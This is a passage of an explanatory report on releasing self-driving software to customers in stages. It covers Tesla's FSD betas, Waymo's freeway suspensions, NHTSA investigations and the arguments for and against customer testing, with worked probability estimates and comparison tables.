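Electrek has estimated that a 25-fold improvement would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, according to Faisal. In the March 2021 call, a Tesla engineer told the California DMV that moving above Level 2 would take about one or two million miles per driver interaction. On Electrek's estimate, version 15 is still short of that by a factor of 20 to 40. The real gap is probably wider, because drivers also take over for non-critical reasons.

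Chinese carmakers have used the same method and described it more openly as testing. They recruited owners for what the Chinese press called "thousand-person" and "ten-thousand-person" tests. Li Auto, for example, gave a new driving system to about 1,000 owners in the summer of 2024, enlarged the group, and released the system to all compatible cars that October. China's government ended such trials in 2025.

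Tesla still delivers its assisted-driving software in mainland China in batches. On 4 December 2026 it announced that it had begun sending the feature to owners there, according to 新浪科技's *特斯拉辅助驾驶分批推送，官网调整产品选项* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. The driver must keep both hands on the wheel and must take over before every motorway toll station, because the software cannot yet drive through one.

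### What a first wave can detect

A first wave protects later customers only if it is likely to run into the faults that matter. Suppose a company sends a new version to 1,000 cars and watches them for 14 days. If each car drives 30 miles a day with the software on, the wave covers

1,000 × 30 × 14 = 420,000 miles.

Now suppose the version has a fault that appears on average once per million miles, such as steering towards a divider where a lane splits. The company should expect 0.42 occurrences. If they come at random, the chance of seeing at least one is

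1 − e^(−0.42) ≈ 0.34

or 34%. About two times out of three, the wave ends without a single occurrence, and the company concludes in good faith that nothing is wrong.

It then releases the version to a fleet of one million such cars, which drive 30 million miles a day. The fault now appears about 30 times a day. On a Level 2 system, most drivers will probably correct it. But even if they catch 99 cases out of 100, they miss one about every three days.

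The chance of finding the fault in time depends on the total mileage, which the company can raise by adding cars or by waiting longer:

| Cars in the wave | Days | Miles | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 90,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 14 | 420,000 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3 million | 95% |
| 10,000 | 14 | 4.2 million | 98.5% |

Tesla's early pilot, which covered 153,000 miles, would have had a 14% chance of encountering the fault. A wave of 16,500 cars, the low estimate for version 12.1, would almost certainly encounter it within two weeks.

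However, a small wave that runs for a long time gives the same information as a large, short one at less risk. A wave of 14,000 cars covers the same 420,000 miles in one day that 1,000 cars cover in two weeks. But engineers need time to notice a fault, understand it and withdraw the software. If that takes three days, the 1,000 cars drive another 90,000 miles in that time, and a second occurrence is unlikely. The 14,000 cars drive 1.26 million miles and should encounter the fault once more, perhaps twice. A company that went straight to a million cars should expect 90 occurrences before it could stop. Each wave should also last longer than the company takes to react.

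A longer wait also exposes the feature to more kinds of driving. The calculation assumes that the fault is equally likely on every mile, which is seldom true. A fault that occurs only in snow will not appear in June however many cars are driving, and one that occurs only at night-time lane closures will not appear among people who commute by day. The company must also recognise the fault when it happens. If it detects only half the occurrences through driver reports and logs, the first wave's 34% falls to 19%.

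Expanding the release in steps is usually the best compromise. After two weeks with 1,000 cars, the company could expand to 10,000 for another two weeks, which would bring the combined chance of finding the fault to 99%. This takes a month, and the count starts again whenever engineers change the software in a way that could affect the fault.

Small waves are much better at detecting common faults. If version 15 needs a critical intervention only once every 50,000 miles, 1,000 cars should record about 8 in two weeks. If the rate were still one per 2,000 miles, they should record about 210. These results are far enough apart that Tesla can check its claim of a 25-fold improvement from the early-access drivers alone, and it could easily publish the count.

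### Staff, invited riders and the public

Driverless taxi companies generally open a new service to employees first, then to people they invite or pick from a waiting list, then to anyone with the app. Waymo followed this order in San Francisco, where it opened the service to everyone in June 2024.

The order in which people get access matters less for safety with driverless taxis than with FSD. A Tesla employee at the wheel may supervise the software better than a customer would, but an employee in the back of a driverless taxi does nothing a customer wouldn't, so a cyclist beside the car faces the same risk either way. Staff and invited riders are mainly useful for reporting jerky braking, bad drop-off points and confusing instructions, and they're more likely than the public to forgive a cancelled trip.

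The safety of the rollout depends instead on limits that apply to the cars. A company can restrict them to a few neighbourhoods, keep them off fast roads, stop them in heavy rain, or run only a small number. Waymo's Safety Board can impose such limits on a new version. These limits also cap the mileage, which reduces how often a hidden fault can appear before someone notices it. Even a small fleet of taxis is informative because a taxi drives much more than a private car. If 100 taxis each covered 150 miles a day, they would reach 450,000 miles in a month, slightly more than the first wave of 1,000 private cars in the example.

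### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo kept its driverless cars off freeways for years. A car whose software can't handle a situation can usually stop on a city street without much danger, but stopping in a freeway lane is itself a hazard. In January 2024, the company announced driverless freeway trips around Phoenix with only employees as passengers. It began offering them to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The staff-only stage had lasted nearly two years, far longer than any of Tesla's waves.

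Six months later, Waymo suspended the service after its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and entered active work zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* dates the suspension to 19 May 2026 and reports that federal records listed 13 incidents. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported that Waymo publicly confirmed the suspension two days later and said it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software". Waymo also recalled about 4,000 cars, but service on ordinary streets continued.

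The long staff-only stage probably involved too few encounters with closed freeway lanes to reveal the problem. A car meets one only if its route passes the site while work is under way, and staff trips in a small number of cars would seldom do that. Alternatively, the problem may have appeared and Waymo thought it had solved it. The company has not published enough about those trips to show which happened.

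According to Engadget, Waymo restarted the service in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, and riders had to use the app to register their interest. By November its cars were using freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101 and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

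The DMV disagreed about how isolated the incidents were. On 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. The cars had kept entering the zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed similar incidents on 18 May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo extended the pause to its other freeway markets, where the DMV has no authority.

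California's freeway restriction covers driverless testing as well as paid rides. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026), so the service has returned to supervised testing, an earlier stage than staff-only rides. Later in November, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars twice on the same day, once because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and once because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The freeway recall followed 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo had no final repair, so the cars stay off freeways for now (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026).

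Each time, Waymo stopped quickly and selectively, before anyone had reported a serious injury from these incidents. Its return in July is harder to defend. Gradual expansion is good for finding unknown faults, but Waymo already knew about this one. It could have staged closed lanes on a track, with cones, barrels and signs in many different positions, and required the software to turn away from every one. If the company did run such a test, either the staged closures were too unlike the real ones or the pass mark was too low, and carrying the public in one city first would not have made up for either.

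A period without incidents is also weak evidence that a repair worked. Suppose the software entered closed lanes once every 500,000 freeway miles, and a partial repair made this ten times rarer. Waymo would then have to drive about 5 million freeway miles, on average, to see the problem again, so a few weeks without an incident in Phoenix could not have shown whether the repair was partial or complete.

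California's terms for reopening come closer to an acceptance test. According to Potter, Waymo must show that its driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV has not announced when it will decide, how many staged closures the cars must handle, or how many failures would count as unreliable.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its own taxi service in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, with a small number of Model Y cars in a limited area. It invited the first riders, many of them influencers. An employee sat in the front passenger seat to monitor the driving and could stop the car. Tesla later admitted the general public and enlarged the area, and for freeway trips it moved the monitor to the driver's seat. In January 2026 it began carrying passengers in a few cars with no monitor, while most of the fleet still had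 one.

Private FSD customers never go through the intermediate stage of having an onboard monitor. A paid employee whose only task is to watch the car should be more attentive than an owner driving home. But the employee can't easily steer from the passenger seat, so they can prevent fewer kinds of crash than a safety driver at the wheel.

By July 2026 Tesla's cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without a supervisor, in six cities in two states. Elluswamy gave these figures on a call with investors and described the safety record as impeccable, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉FSD v15早期版本已上路，Robotaxi车队率先搭载* (2026). The distance is slightly less than the first wave covers in the example. Even if the software had stayed the same throughout, the cars would have had only a 32% chance of encountering a fault that appears once per million miles. A clean record over that distance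 is an achievement for a new service and rules out frequent serious errors, but it leaves rarer ones largely untested. In July Tesla also extended unsupervised rides to Miami, Orlando and Tampa.

Elluswamy said on that call that the robotaxis had already moved to early builds of version 15, with about 40% of the planned improvements in place. IT之家 also reports that these builds had met Tesla's internal targets, but does not give the targets. Private owners, who must supervise the software and can take control, got version 15 four months later. The first outside users of version 15 were therefore passengers in cars running unfinished software, with nobody at the wheel and no way to correct the steering. This order is less strange than it sounds, because the robotaxis keep to areas that Tesla has chosen, while owners may drive anywhere.

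## The case for customer betas: real roads expose faults that internal tests miss

Owners can use FSD on roads that Tesla's engineers have never seen and in weather they did not plan for. Supporters of customer betas see this as the main benefit. They argue that rare situations are too numerous to script, and that a company's own staff cannot cover every vehicle and condition. They also argue that a supervising driver limits the harm while the software improves, and that if the finished system will save lives, each month of delay means more deaths.

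### Too many rare situations to script

Rare situations can be common in total even if each one is very rare. Suppose the software mishandles 10,000 kinds of odd event, such as a traffic light hanging sideways after a storm, and each kind occurs once every 100 million miles. A car will then meet one of them about every 10,000 miles. Paid drivers who cover a million miles will encounter about 100 kinds. If engineers fix all of those, the car will still meet an unfixed one about every 10,100 miles. A customer fleet that drives 100 million miles will encounter about 6,300 kinds, and fixing those lengthens the interval to about 27,000 miles.

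This is a strong argument for a large fleet, but it assumes that engineers recognise and fix every problem the fleet encounters. Tesla left out that condition in a public post quoted in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The company said that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". That is about 200 million miles a day, but it includes miles that people drive by hand. A car can also pass through a strange scenario without anyone at Tesla learning that the software would have handled it badly.

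Vehicles vary as well as roads. In October 2021 Musk said, in a remark Smith quotes, that internal testers cannot cover every combination of hardware and conditions. This was partly an excuse, because Tesla had just withdrawn a faulty version from its beta customers, but it is true that a fault may appear only with one combination of computer, camera and software settings.

Users vary too, and ordinary users make mistakes that expert testers avoid. A supporter of Tesla's beta, writing in CleanTechnica after a career in software, tells a family story, possibly embellished, about a French carmaker that lent prototypes to its own mechanics. The mechanics maintained the cars so well that nobody complained, and the production model was a disaster. For its next prototype, the company chose farmers who had only driven horses. They changed gear without the clutch and stepped on the brake and accelerator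 together in wooden shoes, and the resulting car was the Citroën 2CV.

The same writer argues that neural networks make outside testers more necessary. Testers normally compare a program with its specification, and only users can reveal that the specification itself is wrong. A neural network learns from examples and has no detailed specification to test against.

The writer also says that a company isn't ready for a beta if it can still improve its product through its own tests. Tesla's first customer release in 2020 did not meet that condition. A month later, Tesla told California's motor vehicle department that the software still could not handle road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones. Engineers can stage all of these on a track, so they did not need customers to find these faults.

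### The driver as a safeguard

In a Level 2 car, a software mistake harms nobody if the driver corrects it in time. Engineers can also use the correction to work out where to look for the fault. On this view, a customer beta finds faults with fairly little harm, because most of them result in a driver takeover and a video clip.

Even a fully attentive driver needs time to react, and some faults allow much more of it than others. A car that wrongly pulls away from a red light, accelerating gently at 2 metres per second squared, moves only 4 metres in the first two seconds. If a car crosses the centre line at 45 mph towards another car at the same speed, the gap between them shrinks by about 80 metres in the same time. The driver can usually stop the first car before it reaches the cross traffic, but may be unable to prevent a collision in the second case.

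This difference is central to NHTSA's current investigation of FSD's traffic violations. In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the agency accepts that the driver is responsible at all times but asks whether some of the software's actions happen so unexpectedly that they "forestall the driver's supervision". If they do, supervision fails as a safeguard against the faults for which it matters most.

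### The cost of delay

In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, told a symposium, "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect." He pointed to the 35,200 people who had died on American roads the year before and asked how many more would die during the wait. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how two researchers at the American policy institute tried to answer that question.

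In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing the sale of automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the researchers compared these policies across 500 scenarios, varying how the vehicles are introduced, how quickly people adopt them and how fast they improve.

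Kalra and Groves found that releasing autonomous vehicles early nearly always saved more lives than waiting, and over 30 years they found no combination of conditions in which waiting saved more. Early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

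The result assumes that the vehicles are already safer than the average driver on the day of release and that using them on the road makes them improve faster. Neither assumption is known to hold for a given beta.

If automated cars did a fifth of the driving in a country with 35,200 road deaths a year, they would prevent roughly 700 deaths a year if they were 10% safer than human drivers, and cause roughly 700 more if they were 10% more dangerous. So if the first assumption is wrong and the cars are more dangerous than people, early release increases deaths in the short term.

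But the second assumption can matter more than the first. If the mature system does half of all driving and prevents 80% of the deaths that would otherwise occur in that driving, it will save about 14,000 lives a year. A year of early release that caused 700 deaths would prevent as many if it brought the mature system forward by about 18 days. A supporter of customer betas can therefore concede that the software is still worse than a human driver and argue for releasing it anyway.

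That version of the argument is hard to dismiss, but the same figures would justify almost any release that somebody expected to learn from. It also needs evidence that customer use produces a mature system sooner than the realistic alternative, which is usually to test in another way. A company could hire more test drivers, run a smaller beta for longer, or spend another month in simulation. Kalra and Groves did not compare customer testing with paid testing. Waymo reached driverless service without asking its customers to supervise the software, although only in areas it had chosen, whereas Tesla wants a system that works almost anywhere.

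RAND's model also concerns vehicles that drive themselves, whereas FSD needs a person to supervise it. The comparison for FSD is therefore between a person supervising software and a person driving alone, and supervising may be safer or more dangerous however well the software could drive by itself.

### Five faults and how they came to light

If customer betas work as their supporters say, customers should find faults and the company should repair them quickly, before the faults cause much harm. Tesla's dealings with NHTSA provide five cases for checking this.

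| Case | Fault | Who brought it into the open | Time to a repair | Known harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD Beta 10.3 (October 2021) | False collision warnings and sudden braking | Beta customers | About two days | None |
| Rolling stops (recall of early 2022) | Car rolls through stop signs by design | NHTSA | 15 months from release to the decision to remove it | None |
| Intersections and speed limits (recall of February 2023) | Wrong lane use, incomplete stops, late response to speed limits | NHTSA | Repair promised within weeks of the recall | No injuries |
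| Traffic violations (investigation since October 2025) | Running red lights, entering oncoming lanes | Owners who complained to NHTSA, crash reports, news media | One intersection dealt with, the rest unresolved | 14 crashes, 23 injuries |
| Low visibility (investigation since October 2024) | No timely warning when glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras | Crash reports | Tesla began one update seven months after a fatal crash | 9 crashes, 1 death |

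#### Version 10.3

Tesla sent FSD Beta 10.3 to customers late on Saturday, 23 October 2021. Reports of false alarms and braking began to arrive the next morning, and Tesla reacted within hours, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the form on which a manufacturer describes a defect. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* reported that some drivers' cars braked repeatedly even at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

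A second version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* attributes the fault to software that registered negative speeds for other vehicles, which could set off the warning and the brakes. Justia's *TESLA MODEL Y 2021* traces the problem to a communication error and lists 25 October as the start of the repair. Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes or injuries.

This episode shows the case for customer betas at its strongest. Internal tests had missed a dangerous fault, customers noticed it overnight, and an over-the-air update removed it before anyone was hurt. But a fault that draws complaints by the next morning is a common one, and a much smaller group would probably have found it. If only one car in 100 showed the fault on its first day, a group of 300 cars would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. Tesla had sent the faulty version to about 11,700 cars. The episode is much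 stronger evidence for testing outside the company than for starting with that many cars.

#### The rolling stop

Human drivers often creep past a stop sign when nobody is coming, and Tesla programmed FSD Beta to do the same. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes the rolling stop as a "functionality" introduced in the release of 20 October 2020. The car could pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla later offered drivers a choice of driving styles and said the most assertive one might perform rolling stops.

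Tesla's engineers had intentionally designed the car to roll through stop signs, so a car that did so at 5 mph passed their test. Stop signs require a full stop, and NHTSA met Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the feature. Tesla decided to disable it on 20 January. The company knew of no crashes or injuries from it.

More beta miles would not have solved this problem, because customer feedback reveals where the software departs from what the company or the customer wants, and here both may have been content. A driver in a hurry is unlikely to complain that the car saved two seconds at an empty junction. The dispute was over the acceptance criterion, and someone outside the beta had to challenge it.

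#### Intersections in 2023 and again in 2025

In January 2023 NHTSA told Tesla that FSD Beta could drive dangerously at intersections and asked for a recall. The software could go straight from a turn-only lane, pass a stop sign without stopping fully, or enter an intersection on a yellow light without due caution. It could also respond too slowly when the speed limit changed. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but recalled nearly 363,000 cars in February and promised an over-the-air software update within weeks.

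Tesla's recall filing listed 18 warranty claims that might be related to the faults, and reported no known injuries or deaths. The latest claim dated from September 2022, four months before NHTSA asked for the recall. If those claims concerned the same faults, customers had found them and told Tesla, but the company issued the recall only after the regulator asked for it.

Some of these mistakes appear again in the investigation that NHTSA opened on 7 October 2025. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and began with 58 reports, 44 of them complaints that owners had sent to the agency. Eleven of the reports allege that a car went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane. Tesla had rebuilt much of the software since 2023, so the cause may be new. Even if it is, a kind of error that a recall was meant to remove had returned to customers' cars, which regression tests are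 supposed to prevent.

Other reports describe more dangerous behaviour. In six crashes, a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an intersection against a red light and hit other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries. Some of the cars had apparently stopped fully, then set off while the light was still red. In other reports, the car entered an oncoming lane or tried to turn the wrong way into a road, sometimes leaving the driver little time to react.

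Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which is the strongest support in the file for customer betas. Red lights are an ordinary thing to test, but no company can send its own staff through every signalled intersection in the United States, and this one evidently confused the software repeatedly. NHTSA learned that the problem might be repeatable partly by working with Maryland's transport authority and state police. It understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. There is no public information on whether Tesla had already identified the intersection from its own data, and a fix at one intersection may leave the general weakness in place at others.

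By December 2025 the file had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The agency asked Tesla for every related complaint and for its view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. Tesla asked for more time because it still had to read 8,313 search results and could read only about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The results came from searching its records for words that people might use to describe a traffic violation.

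Most of those records probably have nothing to do with traffic violations. But if Tesla had routinely sorted its customers' reports by type of violation, it would not have needed a keyword search and five weeks of reading to count the reports of violations. Tesla may sort violations using video and driving data instead. If so, it had not yet linked that system to its customers' reports.

NHTSA moved most of the deadlines to 23 February 2026. As of 5 December 2026, the agency does not appear to have closed the investigation, moved it to the next stage or obtained a recall.

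#### Glare, fog and dust

The low-visibility investigation is further along. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. It also developed software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, and by March 2026 it had found nine. In one, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

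NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla filed its report of the fatal crash on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update the next day. NHTSA does not give the date Tesla learned of the crash, so it's unclear how much of the seven months between the crash and the report was Tesla's delay. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

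These crashes fit poorly with the argument from rare situations, because NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common" and a customer fleet meets low sun every clear evening. The hard part was detecting that the software could not see properly, since a car that misses this may also fail to flag the moment for engineers. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks Tesla may therefore have under-reported them for part of the period. In the rare-events example, a fleet that detects only half of the events it meets takes twice as long to gather the same evidence, and it gathers none about a kind of fault that it never detects.

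On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which TTNews noted could lead it to seek a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, and Electrek reported that the agency was looking at six more possibly related incidents. On 2 July NHTSA sent Tesla another long list of questions. Among other things, it asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" and why, in 2024, Tesla changed the alert for impaired vision from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA has announced no recall or closure since, and the analysis appears to still be open in December 2026.

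### What recalls and investigations leave out

Only one of the five cases, version 10.3, went as supporters of customer betas would predict. This doesn't mean betas succeed only one time in five, because faults reach NHTSA's files mostly when the ordinary process has failed or someone has complained. When customers' takeovers reveal a clumsy left turn and Tesla fixes it in the next update, there is usually no recall and no public record. There may well be thousands of such fixes. Tesla's work in San Francisco's Sunset District, where frequent takeovers led the company to send in test drivers, became public only because a former employee described it.

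Some investigations end without a recall. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas after more than four years because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The two investigations now open may end the same way.

Still, the cases indicate which faults a customer beta is good at finding. Drivers quickly report a fault that is frequent, obvious and unpleasant, like phantom braking. They have little reason to report a convenient one, like the rolling stop, and may not notice a hidden one, like a camera dazzled by the sun, until it is too late. In the traffic-violation case, customers found the faults and at least 44 of them wrote to the government. Tesla's defenders are right that real roads exposed these problems, but exposure makes nobody safer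 until the company recognises the fault, agrees that it is one and repairs it everywhere.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

A fatal crash in June 2026 seemed at first to belong with these cases. On 19 June, a Tesla Model 3 drove at high speed along a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and hit a brick house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving-assistance system was engaged at the time, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). NHTSA opened a special investigation three days later. It was one of 46 in a decade involving Teslas with such technology, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026).

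The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, published its first findings on 15 July. Its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that the driver had engaged FSD. But data from the car indicate that the driver then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street has a 30 mph limit and ends at a junction where through traffic must turn right. The car went straight on at more than 70 mph, in daylight and on a dry road.

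These findings make it unlikely that FSD chose the speed. Ashok Elluswamy had said much the same for Tesla within days of the crash, and Fortune (2026) reported the NTSB's findings as a sign that the software was not to blame. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* goes further and says the NTSB concluded that the driver caused the crash, but the board calls its findings preliminary and is still determining the probable cause.

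Investigators have not publicly established why the driver pressed the pedal. The driver told police about passing out, The Next Web reports, and the driver's phone contained searches about FSD not being aggressive enough. The driver faces a manslaughter charge, according to Notebookcheck. The NTSB has not explained what FSD did in the last seconds or whether the car gave any warning. For now, the crash is not evidence of a fault that testing missed, but it is a reminder that a driver who can correct the software's mistakes can also override it when it is driving safely.

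The Katy case also shows how crash counts can mislead. FSD was "engaged", but that word alone would have given a very misleading impression of what happened. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes in which a Tesla system was reportedly engaged. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them.

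## The case against customer betas: untrained testers and bystanders who never agreed

The best-known critics of customer betas accept that developers must test unfinished software on public roads, but object to having customers do the testing. They want trained drivers, a written test plan and a safety management system, an organisation's routine for finding risks and checking that its precautions work. They also object that a beta endangers people who never agreed to it.

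### What the critics want instead

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of self-driving companies, nonprofits and academics, criticised Tesla two days after the first release of FSD Beta in October 2020. PAVE said that using "untrained consumers to validate beta-level software on public roads" was dangerous and inconsistent with industry norms. Its members included Ford, General Motors and Waymo, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Regulator Vows to ‘Closely Monitor’ New Tesla Self-Driving Software* (2020), so some of the criticism came from Tesla's competitors.

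The NTSB has no such commercial interest. In a letter to NHTSA, the NTSB (2021) wrote that Tesla was testing highly automated technology on public roads "with limited oversight or reporting requirements". The board had investigated the first fatal crash of an automated test car, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and had recommended that Uber, the car's operator, complete a safety management system made up of a safety policy, risk management, checks that the precautions work, and promotion of safety among staff.

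The NTSB also wanted developers to send their safety plans to NHTSA, and it wanted states to have experts review each application before granting a test permit. The application would have to explain how the company would deal with an inattentive driver. But the board can only make recommendations, and NHTSA had not acted on these.

In September 2021, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that "basic safety issues have to be addressed" before Tesla expanded its FSD software to more city streets, Gizmodo reported. The next month she wrote to Musk that giving FSD to customers to test undercut Tesla's claim to put safety first, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021).

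That September, law professor William Widen and autonomous vehicle safety engineer Philip Koopman argued in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* that Tesla was really developing a Level 4 system. They concluded that Tesla's customers should follow the same rules as other companies' test drivers.

Jake Fisher, who ran car testing at Consumer Reports, complained that customers were "paying to be test engineers" without adequate protection. Consumer Reports' experts had watched videos of FSD Beta 9 in which cars missed turns, scraped bushes and headed for parked vehicles, according to its article *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*. The experts had not yet driven this version, and videos that owners choose to post can't show how common such mistakes are.

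### How a test driver's preparation compares with a customer's

SAE J3018 is the industry's guidance for testing prototype automated driving systems on public roads. It covers test drivers' training, monitoring and workload, as well as route selection, pre-trip checks, debriefs and incident response. In *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), Koopman urged every company that tests on public roads to follow the guidance.

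J3018 costs money, but an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published a free precursor, AVSC (2019). SAE (2020) describes a revision of J3018 to incorporate the consortium's recommendations. The table compares those recommendations with what Tesla's beta customers received.

| | Trained test driver | FSD Beta customer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Three years' experience with no serious moving violations, a driving assessment, a drug test, a background check, and interviews to assess attitude to safety | Tesla's invitation at first, then a Safety Score; from November 2022, any buyer in North America |
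| Training | Classroom, closed course and supervised road driving, with written and practical exams | A phone call for the first outsiders, later a video |
| Practice with failures | Instructors make the system fail on a closed course | None |
| Crew | Two people during early testing | The owner |
| Route | Part of the test plan | Wherever the owner wants to go |
| Briefing | At least daily, on software changes, known limitations, road conditions and weather | Release notes and on-screen warnings |
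| Working time | A written limit on hours, with a 15-minute break every two hours as a baseline | The owner decides |
| Distractions | No personal phone, food or headphones; conversation only about safe operation | An instruction to pay attention |
| Monitoring | A proven system that warns the driver or records data for review | Automatic warnings, which Tesla strengthened over time |
| After the trip | A debrief, with a record of every unplanned takeover | Automatic data collection and optional feedback |
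| Later checks | Repeat tests of driving skill and knowledge of the current software | No repeat exam |

Practice with failures is probably the most valuable item on the list. On a closed course, a trainee can learn what a failure looks like and how quickly to react, with no other road users nearby. Beta customers first encounter a failure on public roads, where the consortium says companies should never stage one.

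The briefing matters because an update can break something the driver has learned to rely on. In September 2021 Kim Paquette, a beta tester in Rhode Island, found that version 10 failed at tasks the software had previously managed, such as sharing a narrow street with oncoming traffic. Paquette had to intervene several times a minute in an 18-minute video, according to Vice's *How Tesla’s ‘Self-Driving’ Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics*. If the engineers had known of such a change, they would have told a professional crew before the drive.

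In November 2022, Tesla opened the software to customers it had previously considered not safe enough to test it, according to Carrier Management. Tesla also let them choose which roads to use it on. It had told the NTSB that limits on where a system may operate don't apply at Level 2, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

Formal training does not guarantee safety either. Koopman notes that J3018 says little about measuring whether a safety driver reduces the risk, and seems to assume that training will be enough. Uber's paid operator in Tempe still failed to watch the road. By contrast, Tesla's early testers were generally alert and intervened quickly in the videos Vice reviewed, perhaps because the software was still too poor to trust.

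Trained crews are also expensive. By early 2023 Tesla's beta fleet was driving about a million miles a day. If a two-person crew covers 150 miles in a shift, Tesla would have needed more than 13,000 people on the road every day to match that. But far fewer could have found faults as common as the ones in Paquette's video.

### The people outside the car

The consent argument begins with the customer, who asks for the software and sees a warning about it. Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech* reported that Tesla told its first testers to be ready to act immediately, "especially around blind corners, crossing intersections, and in narrow driving situations". The warning gives no error rate, so customers can't know how much risk they are accepting, but they know there is some and can decline the beta or switch it off.

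Bryan Reimer, who studies vehicle automation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Consumer Reports that pedestrians and other drivers are unaware of the test vehicle and "have not consented to take on this risk". They can opt out only by staying away from the road.

Vice reports that in September 2021 Galileo Russell, a YouTuber, was testing the beta under the Seattle monorail when the car swerved right, across a pedestrian crossing and into the path of several people. Russell braked, took the wheel and apologised to them. He had joined Tesla's early-access programme and knew that the software made mistakes, but the people on the crossing probably had no idea that they were part of a test.

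All driving endangers pedestrians, but critics object to the additional risk that people face so that a company can improve its product, particularly when trained drivers could collect much of the same information. The customer's consent cannot justify imposing that risk on others.

The objection that bystanders never agreed works better as a claim that developers must take good precautions and get approval from someone who represents the people they cannot ask. If it required each person's consent, it would rule out every road test, because no company could ask everyone on a street. Pedestrians have not agreed to Waymo's supervised tests either. The critics accept tests with trained drivers, so they can't be requiring individual consent.

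### The comparison with medical research

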